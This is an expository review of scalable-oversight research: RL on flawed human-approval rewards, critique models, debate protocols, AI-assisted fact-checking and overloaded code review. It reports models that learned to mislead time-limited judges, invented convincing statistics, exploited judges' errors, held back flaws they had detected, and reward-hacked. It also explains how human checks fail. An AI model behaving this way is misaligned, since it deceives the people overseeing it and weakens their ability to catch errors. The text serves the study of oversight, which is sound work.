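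During training, Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, they trained one model against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a reward model built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem, because judges in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all simple.

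| Training reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: imitated verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers before training with wrong answers after it.

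The judges tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the judges, depending on the reward. The programming result is the least certain because it is based on ten people and is only just statistically significant.

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote, but after training, wrong programs could pass all of a judge's three to five tests. One such program passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but often failed a judge's first test. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their tests and less on following the code's logic. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently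 for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. One judge accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

### Skill, time or persuasion?

The reading judges certainly lacked time. They had three minutes, and reading 3,700 words takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute. It is less clear that they lacked skill, since other people had created the gold standard by answering the same questions without a time limit. But the judges worked under the same conditions before and after training, so neither shortage explains why their error rates rose.

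Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards only for right answers, or for programs that passed every unit test, and had people judge the results on 160 of the original questions. This time correctness improved, and judges' false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. On programs, judges' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. On reading questions, the models' arguments were often unconvincing, because training had not rewarded them for persuading anyone, and judges tended to say they were unsure. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the outputs misleading.

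One objection is that both models were small, with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far weaker than those of 2026. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be more convincing. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Another objection is that the programming reward encouraged programs that pass simple tests and fail hard ones. This objection doesn't apply to the Chatbot Arena votes, which are a widely used source of human feedback.

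Because of the time limits, the results are also a poor guide to what an expert with several hours would catch. The results are more relevant to ordinary human feedback, since, as Wen and colleagues point out, much of it comes from anonymous users who spend perhaps a minute on each answer. The study didn't compare more and less capable judges, so it doesn't show how much expertise would help.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training of this kind, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses got the top rating, a 48 per cent increase. Empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading also became more common. This fits Wen and colleagues' results, but the study measured the language of the responses, not whether people believed anything false. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and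 the number of citations, all of which a model can increase without becoming more accurate.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in AI systems' written reasoning about pictures. Missing premises were harder to spot than contradictions or fabrications, for human readers and six AI models, including GPT-5.2. When a model leaves out an awkward fact, the reader has no false statement to find. The reader has to know or work out what should be there, which depends more on skill than on careful reading.

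### Explanations that made errors harder to catch

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. Each person judged 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30 per cent of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an AI model's explanation.

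| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% | about 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% | about 2% |

We can work out the last two columns from the others, given that 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. They show that overall accuracy can be misleading. The three groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who read the explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the full article. The explanations also led people to accept nearly all the correct answers, which offset most of the loss in accuracy. If half the answers had been wrong, the same rates would give about 82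 per cent accuracy with the article and 69 per cent with the explanations. People were equally confident in all three groups, so their confidence did not indicate which group was accepting more wrong answers.

The experiment's design put AI explanations at a disadvantage. The model was instructed to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, though its explanations sometimes included objections anyway. But participants were told that the model would assess whether each answer was correct and explain its assessment, so they believed they were reading an independent check rather than a one-sided argument. They also couldn't open the article to check the answers themselves. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the risks of one-sided explanations than about AI assistance in general.

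These participants could have found the answers themselves by reading the articles, so a lack of skill doesn't explain their mistakes. The kind of answer mattered more. For single facts, such as a location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did significantly better than people with the AI explanation.

### More code than reviewers can read

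Even skilled reviewers have limited time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests accepted per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

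The company's total output tripled, partly because it had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. For every 100 changes the company handled before the target, it handled roughly 310 by the end. The next table applies the company's review rates to both figures.

| | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
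| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. The extra work was handled mainly through approvals without comment and through automatic review, which rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes. Reviewers weren't especially lenient towards AI. Changes labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance. Reviewers therefore seem to have lacked the time to check more changes closely, rather than the interest.

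Less human review didn't lead to an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Automatic review may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human reviewers may never have caught many of the defects that lead developers to undo a change. The measure may also be too crude. He and colleagues note that it misses many defects, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. They treat their results as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but do not rule out slower damage.

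Reviewers of open-source code also seem to be paying less attention to each line. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code nearly tripled. Human comments per line fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on changes with detectable AI use, and to 46 per cent on other changes. We would expect roughly this decline if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on three times as much code. The decline is only suggestive evidence of reduced attention, because cleaner code might also need fewer comments.

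In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 per cent of respondents reported having more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Studies differ on how many changes get no review. Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed most changes, whether or not AI was used, except those from accounts that submit code in bulk. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most changes made by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. It also found that contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster than core members did, though these contributors presumably knew the code less well.

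### Rare errors

Better AI systems make fewer mistakes, which should make checking easier. But Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review in fields such as patents and publishing, cites earlier research showing that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a larger share of them. If *V* is the number of items, *p* the share with errors and *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch, then

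undetected errors = *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose that 10 per cent of 1,000 items contain errors and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the faulty items, so 20 get through. If a better system makes errors in only 1 per cent of items, but bored reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the faulty ones, 7 get through. If the number of items then triples because the system is so productive, 21 get through, slightly more than at the start.

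Whether rarer errors make people safer overall therefore depends on all three quantities and on which errors remain. If the most damaging errors are among them, people may see the count fall and wrongly conclude that they are safer. Organisers can keep reviewers alert by planting errors, as some crowdsourcing schemes do, but they can only plant kinds of errors they have already thought of.

### When reviewing takes as much effort as writing

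Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it. The reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it, while a person who writes the script acquires that understanding along the way. They say the same of statistical analysis, since deciding whether a method suits the data takes the same knowledge as choosing it. (Feng and Liu call this "verification asymmetry", although the term usually means that checking is easier.)

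They argue this but don't measure it. The argument is most plausible when the reviewer could have written the script and wants to be sure that every line is right. It is less plausible when a quick test settles the question, or when the reviewer would have needed weeks to learn how to write the script. The company that He and colleagues studied is a partial counterexample, since its AI-written changes rarely got line-by-line scrutiny and output still doubled without a visible rise in reversals. But the company saved time partly by checking less, so its results don't show that thorough checking is quick.

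AI-written code can be harder to review in other ways. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for more attention to the people who use coding agents, shows that agents' bug fixes tend to be longer than the reference fixes for the same bugs. An agent can also supply tests, but if it misunderstood the task, its tests may reflect the same mistake, so the reviewer has to check them as well as the code.

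### Limiting the flow of work

Naito describes the shortage of review time with a simple condition. Thorough review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *L* is the time needed to review one item properly and *C* is the total time reviewers have. If the workload *V* × *L* grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which it exceeds their capacity by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth of the workload does more in the long run than a single increase in capacity.

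Research on patent examiners, cited by Naito, provides some evidence of what happens when *L* is reduced. Examiners get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A promoted examiner is unlikely to have become less skilled, so this is fairly direct evidence of the effect of time.

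Some institutions now restrict submissions. In 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for 2027. Its program committee says each paper also needs a video in which an author explains the work. Unlike the cap, the video addresses the problem that AI has made it easier for authors to submit work they don't understand.

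Total submissions can still grow under a per-person limit if more people submit. Times Higher Education reported that submissions to arXiv rose to a record 42,152 in October, the first month of its cap. One month is too short to judge the cap, and the total might have been higher without it. Naito proposes limiting the total workload instead, using features a computer can count, such as the number of pages or patent claims. This avoids spending review time on deciding what to review, but a short submission can still be very hard to check.

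The forecast that reviewers will fall behind assumes that their capacity grows more slowly than the workload. If AI tools sped up checking as much as writing, reviewers could keep up. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect checking to lag. In their economic model, the cost of producing work falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They also argue that companies will often find it profitable to use unverified work because others bear part of the risk. They assume much of this cost difference rather than measuring it.

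### Keeping people able to check

Catalini and colleagues also expect skill to become scarcer. People learn to judge work partly by doing the routine version of it, so automating junior jobs reduces the supply of future experts. An experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite gives this some support. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had developers learn a new programming library with or without AI, and found that using AI impaired their understanding of the concepts and ability to read and debug code.

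Skilled people can also lose track of work they are responsible for. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, who must explain it without AI help. Under this proposal, if nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company could not release anything that depends on it until someone can.

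Auditors could question teams about a small random sample of their projects. If teams failed to understand a quarter of their projects, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one such project. If they failed to understand only 5 per cent, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. No company has yet tried the scheme, and passing an audit would show that a team understands its work, though the work could still contain mistakes.

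## Can AI assistance make hard outputs checkable?

AI assistance can sometimes make hard outputs checkable by replacing a check that a person can't do with smaller ones that they can. In a critique, a model points to a possible flaw and a person decides whether it is real. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. Experiments have shown that critiques help people find more flaws. The evidence that debate helps human judges is thinner, and the most impressive results are theorems about idealised judges.

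### Critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked paid workers to list as many flaws as they could in each of a set of short summaries of passages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model. The workers who saw critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws.

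To test whether workers had simply accepted bad critiques, the researchers had some workers write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Other workers found that flaw 27 per cent of the time on their own and 45 per cent with critiques. The people who planted the flaws also judged the other criticisms, and considered 71 per cent of those made with assistance valid, compared with 73 per cent of those made without. The extra criticisms were therefore about as sound as the others, though even with critiques the workers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

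As Saunders and colleagues acknowledge, summaries are not very hard to check, since a person needs only about ten minutes. The experiment is therefore better evidence that critiques make people more thorough than that critiques let people judge work beyond their ability.

OpenAI later trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors planted subtle bugs in programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of the altered programs, so they had a known answer to compare each critique with. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each altered program. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones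 63 per cent of the time.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but included more false alarms and trivial complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced fewer false alarms than the model alone. Their reviews were more complete than those of unaided contractors, but no more complete than the model's.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors agreed 24 per cent of the time that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6 per cent of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's advantage, because the 24 per cent covers only answers in which it reported a problem. About three in four of the reported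 problems did not substantially lower the rating, so a reviewer has to be able to dismiss bad critiques as well as confirm good ones.

The programs were short, and a bug spread across many files might be hard to explain even after a model has found it. Models may also be worse at finding faults than their other skills suggest. Sinha and colleagues (2025), cited in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), found that language models often fail to refute a subtly wrong program even when they can write a correct one.

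### Flaws that a model detects but doesn't report

A critique helps only if the model reports what it has detected. To test whether models do this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to each question, then chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's estimate of the probability that each answer contained a flaw. The second used the model's written critiques, with a person judging whether each described a real flaw and how serious it was. If choosing by the estimates gives better answers than choosing by the critiques, the model has some information about quality that its critiques don't convey.

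For summaries, the private estimate picked better answers than the critiques did, by about the same margin in small and large models. The critiques did better for adding six-digit numbers and for a set of reading-comprehension questions. The result on summaries doesn't necessarily mean the model was concealing anything. For example, its estimate might have reflected the writing style of a worker whose summaries were often poor, rather than any particular mistake. Whatever the cause, a person can't confirm a flaw that the critiques don't describe.

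### How debate works

If a person can't tell whether a critique is right, another model can criticise it, and a further critique can answer that one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this exchange into a game. Two models give answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true, useful information, and one model's win is the other's loss. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that training both models to win makes them honest.

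*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large code change. Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends the function by tracing it step by step. Bob disputes one step, a call to a software library, and Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

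Irving and colleagues compare the power of debate with classes of problems in complexity theory. If a judge assesses a single answer with no debate, the best the system can do is find a statement *x* that convinces the judge, if one exists. This matches the definition of NP, with *x* as the certificate. If Bob may reply, Alice can win if there is an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge still sides with her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these alternating conditions can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains all of NP and, most theorists believe, much more.

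The judge sees only the argument that the debaters choose, not all the possible ones. Counting primes shows why that can be enough. There are 18 primes from 1 to 64, but suppose Alice claims there are 19. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob then picks the half he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
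|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 51, 0 at 52 | 51 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 51 is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, and Alice loses. The judge had to check six additions and one number. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had given the true count, Bob would have had no false claim to pursue.

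For numbers up to 10^300, the same debate takes only 997 rounds. But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time, and nobody has a practical way to count primes that far. The theorem assumes that the debaters can compute anything. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and leave it to experiments to test whether lying is harder than refuting a lie when the judge is a person.

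### How few human judgements are enough?

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In its protocol, one model writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges only that step. The paper proves that the honest model can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against an opponent with no limit. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the reasoning is. For a contract drafted by AI, people would read only a fixed number of sentences, regardless of the contract's length.

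The proof requires the model to write out its reasoning in enough detail that people could check all of it, given enough time. It also assumes that the debaters can predict what a person would say about any step. It doesn't cover a system that reaches a good answer in a way it can't put into words, as in Leike's example of a drug prediction without an explanation.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate a judge has to read. Suppose the answer depends on a billion simple logical operations. One debater writes down the result of each operation, and the other names one result as wrong. The judge reads 30 bits to identify that operation and three more for its two inputs and claimed result, so 33 bits are enough. For any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of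 the input's length.

This result again assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes. It also measures the judge's work in bits rather than minutes. Checking one logical operation is trivial, but an expert might need all day to check a disputed step in a medical argument.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

A dishonest debater can exploit an honest debater's limits by making an "obfuscated argument". The argument is wrong, and both sides may know it, but neither can find the faulty step. According to a 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, which Barnes described in 2020.

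Suppose, for example, that Alice claims a certain 250-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 125-digit primes. Bob knows she is wrong because fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice then splits the range of possible factors in half and asserts that neither half contains a factor. One assertion is false, but Bob would have to find a factor to know which, and factoring one number of this size took 2,700 core-years. If he instead guesses which half contains a factor, and Alice keeps splitting the half he picks, he has to guess right about 415 times in a row to find it.

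Here Bob could show the judge the fast test, if the rules allowed it, but a long argument about law or medicine may have no such test. The judge can't solve this by accepting every argument in which Bob finds no flaw, because that would reward obfuscation. Rejecting every argument too complicated for Bob to check would also exclude correct ones.

The 2023 protocol avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write everything out, but this is a lot of work. In the software example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

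#### Asking for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper, Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate that she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

Suppose Alice splits the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one does, but not which, so he gives the claim about each range a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. Those estimates are consistent with one of the claims being false, which is enough to reject her conclusion. To win, Alice has to identify an estimate that is clearly wrong, but she can't because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

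But the same tactic would defeat Alice if the number really were prime. Bob could still take a tenth of a per cent off the probability of each part, and none of his estimates would be far enough out for her to challenge. The protocol therefore accepts only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of their parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob wins on average even against unstable arguments, using about as much computation as Alice. Instability therefore makes the overseer miss some correct answers but doesn't let false ones through. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the paper's main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

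#### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves a stronger guarantee with a simpler protocol. In its example, a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice asserts that 66 meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a 26 per cent chance of catching a false assertion. With ten random picks, he has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

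If Alice instead asserts that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol lets him object that the argument is too sensitive, in which case Alice loses.

Each paper may need its own debate, with further parts below it. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false part at each of three levels, a single run has a one-in-64 chance of catching a dishonest Alice. About 190 runs would catch her 95 per cent of the time, while checking every part three levels down would mean judging 970,299 parts.

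In the 2025 protocol, Bob's winning strategy depends on what Alice does, and the guarantee holds only on average across questions. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements but no information about how they reach them.

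The limit on sensitive arguments is a problem for safety claims such as "None of these 1,000 files contains a backdoor", which is as sensitive as a claim can be, since one bad file makes it false. To defend it under either protocol, Alice would need overlapping evidence, such as several kinds of test that would each expose the same backdoor. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also discusses theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026), which finds that systematic mistakes by human judges could let dishonest debaters win.

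### Do people judge better with an AI assistant?

Experiments with people have used much simpler procedures than these protocols. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable AI model while answering multiple-choice questions. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. The participants can't consult experts, but the researchers can use expert answers afterwards to see who was right. One set of questions came from specialised exams. The other was about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit per question.

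| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people alone or the model alone. But the results come from only four people per task, after Bowman and colleagues excluded one unusually strong participant from each task. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which overseers of a more capable system could not do.

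Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that people who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People may have done well mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which would make the results less encouraging. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Someone who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses among four options on the others will score about 57 per cent. If they replace their guesses with answers from a model that is right 57 per cent of the time, they will score about 76 per cent without ever judging whether the model is right. The advantage would disappear once the model could answer every question the person could.

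#### Confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, so that few participants would know the answers. In both studies the AI model was right 75 per cent of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with the model. They were 71 per cent accurate in the end, slightly worse than if they had always accepted its answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a very short debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, though these people did better on the questions the model got wrong.

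In the second study, 106 freelancers read the model's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions the model suggested they look into. Those with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, and those without it 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped.

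After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. Ten people who did the research without seeing an AI answer were also 73 per cent accurate, and two of them beat all 106 participants in the main study. The group is too small for firm conclusions, but its results suggest that seeing the model's answer can stop a good researcher from finding its mistakes.

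#### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Google DeepMind had more success by giving people only the cases where they were likely to help. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's AI model Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of ratings that agreed as a measure of its confidence. They kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62 per cent and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people.

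| Who rated the sentences | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with the lowest AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people rating the 280 using its evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on sentences where the AI's confidence was low, so combining the two beat either alone. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it worked well on these sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

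The form of help mattered a great deal. Jain and colleagues gave separate groups different parts of the fact-checker's output. When the verdict was right, people who saw it and the reasoning behind it were right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for unaided people, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than unaided people. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent when the AI was right, and did no harm when it was wrong (64.0 per cent against 61.5). A one-turn debate, in which the AI argued for both verdicts, neither helped nor hurt.

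These findings fit the conservation experiment by Irons and colleagues, in which one-sided AI explanations led people to accept wrong answers. When the AI gives only evidence, raters have to draw their own conclusion because there is no verdict to adopt.

The benefit disappeared when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then. Individuals' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. The evidence no longer helped, and the full output made raters less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent in the table, because the raters with evidence worked later than the unaided raters. Combining unaided raters with the AI still improved accuracy in the last round, to 90.3 per cent.

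#### Debates with human judges

Early tests of debate had mixed results. Carro and colleagues write that short debates didn't help people answer questions about stories. In a later experiment, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

Carro and colleagues ran their own tests with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and each side made three statements of up to 100 words. The researchers designed the questions so that about half the judges would start with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two claims before and after reading one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single adviser was instructed to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, accuracy went from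 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

This is some evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, though not strong evidence. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct judgements out of 92, and coin tosses would often do as well as 53. The debate group also started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The result was more promising when several judges voted and their votes were weighted by confidence, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

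### Gains shown only with AI judges

Most debate training uses another AI model as the judge instead of a person. Carro and colleagues found that such judges don't reliably benefit from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although the fall wasn't statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

Carro and colleagues also review studies that trained the debaters and got better results. Wells and colleagues (2026) used a weaker model as judge and improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) provided the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. Li and colleagues mention a related method for mathematics, in which one model criticises a proof and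 another criticises the critique, which should help to filter out false alarms.

It is uncertain whether these gains will last as the supervised systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability between overseer and system, but success rates in all four games fell as the system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that models cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check, because judging a contest of persuasion is so hard.

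McAleese and colleagues describe the test that would matter most for human oversight, which is to train one model on feedback from people with AI assistance and another on feedback from people without it, then compare the two. They considered this too expensive, so they measured how many bugs people caught. Catching more bugs should produce better feedback, but if the AI assistants also give people new, consistent biases, training on their feedback could make the model worse.

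## What breaks down when there is no gold standard?

Without a gold standard, people can still check work, but they can't find out how often their checks are wrong. The Foldit team found the flaws in its score only because it could make the proteins and see which ones folded. For much of the work that people may want from AI systems, the true answers come late, are expensive to get, or never come.

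### Late, costly and missing answers

A forecasting question has a true answer that nobody knows yet. If a model gives a 30 per cent chance that women will hold more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, anyone can look up the answer in 2035. By then, developers will probably have replaced the model many times, so its track record will be that of a system nobody uses any more. Questions about next month can be checked sooner, but a model's success on them is weaker evidence that it can forecast the next decade.

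Other answers can be obtained but are expensive, especially when even rare failures matter. To be 95 per cent confident that a procedure fails less than once in 1,000 uses, researchers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would cost $30 million at $10,000 a trial. If each trial lasts five years, they must wait five years even if they run all the trials at once. They can still pay for a few true answers and use them to estimate a verifier's error rate, as organisers of crowd work can with a small sample.

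Sometimes nobody can ever learn the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that when a court keeps a suspect in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime if released. The court can therefore count its mistakes only among the people it released. In other cases, people disagree about what the right answer is, such as whether a court's sentence is fair or a short story is good.

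### Why the verifier's errors stay hidden

Suppose a verifier accepts 700 of 1,000 pieces of work. The overseer sees only the 70 per cent acceptance rate, which equals *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *p* is the share of work that is correct, *m* is the share of correct work the verifier rejects, and *f* is the share of incorrect work it accepts. Many combinations of *p*, *m* and *f* produce the same acceptance rate.

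| Work that is correct (*p*) | False negatives (*m*) | False positives (*f*) | Accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 25% | 25% | 96% |
| 40% | 10% | 57% | 51% |

A perfect verifier and one that accepts more than half of the wrong answers can produce the same count. Checking 100 pieces of accepted work against the true answers would easily distinguish them, because the perfect verifier's sample would contain no mistakes and the other's would contain about 49.

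It is also hard to improve a verifier without true answers. If a stricter version accepts 60 per cent of the work instead of 70, it may be rejecting more bad work or more good work. A rising acceptance rate during training is just as ambiguous, because the model may be producing better work or exploiting the verifier's errors, which is known as reward hacking. The Dawid–Skene method can estimate error rates without true answers, but only by assuming that several verifiers make independent errors.

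### Checking answers against each other

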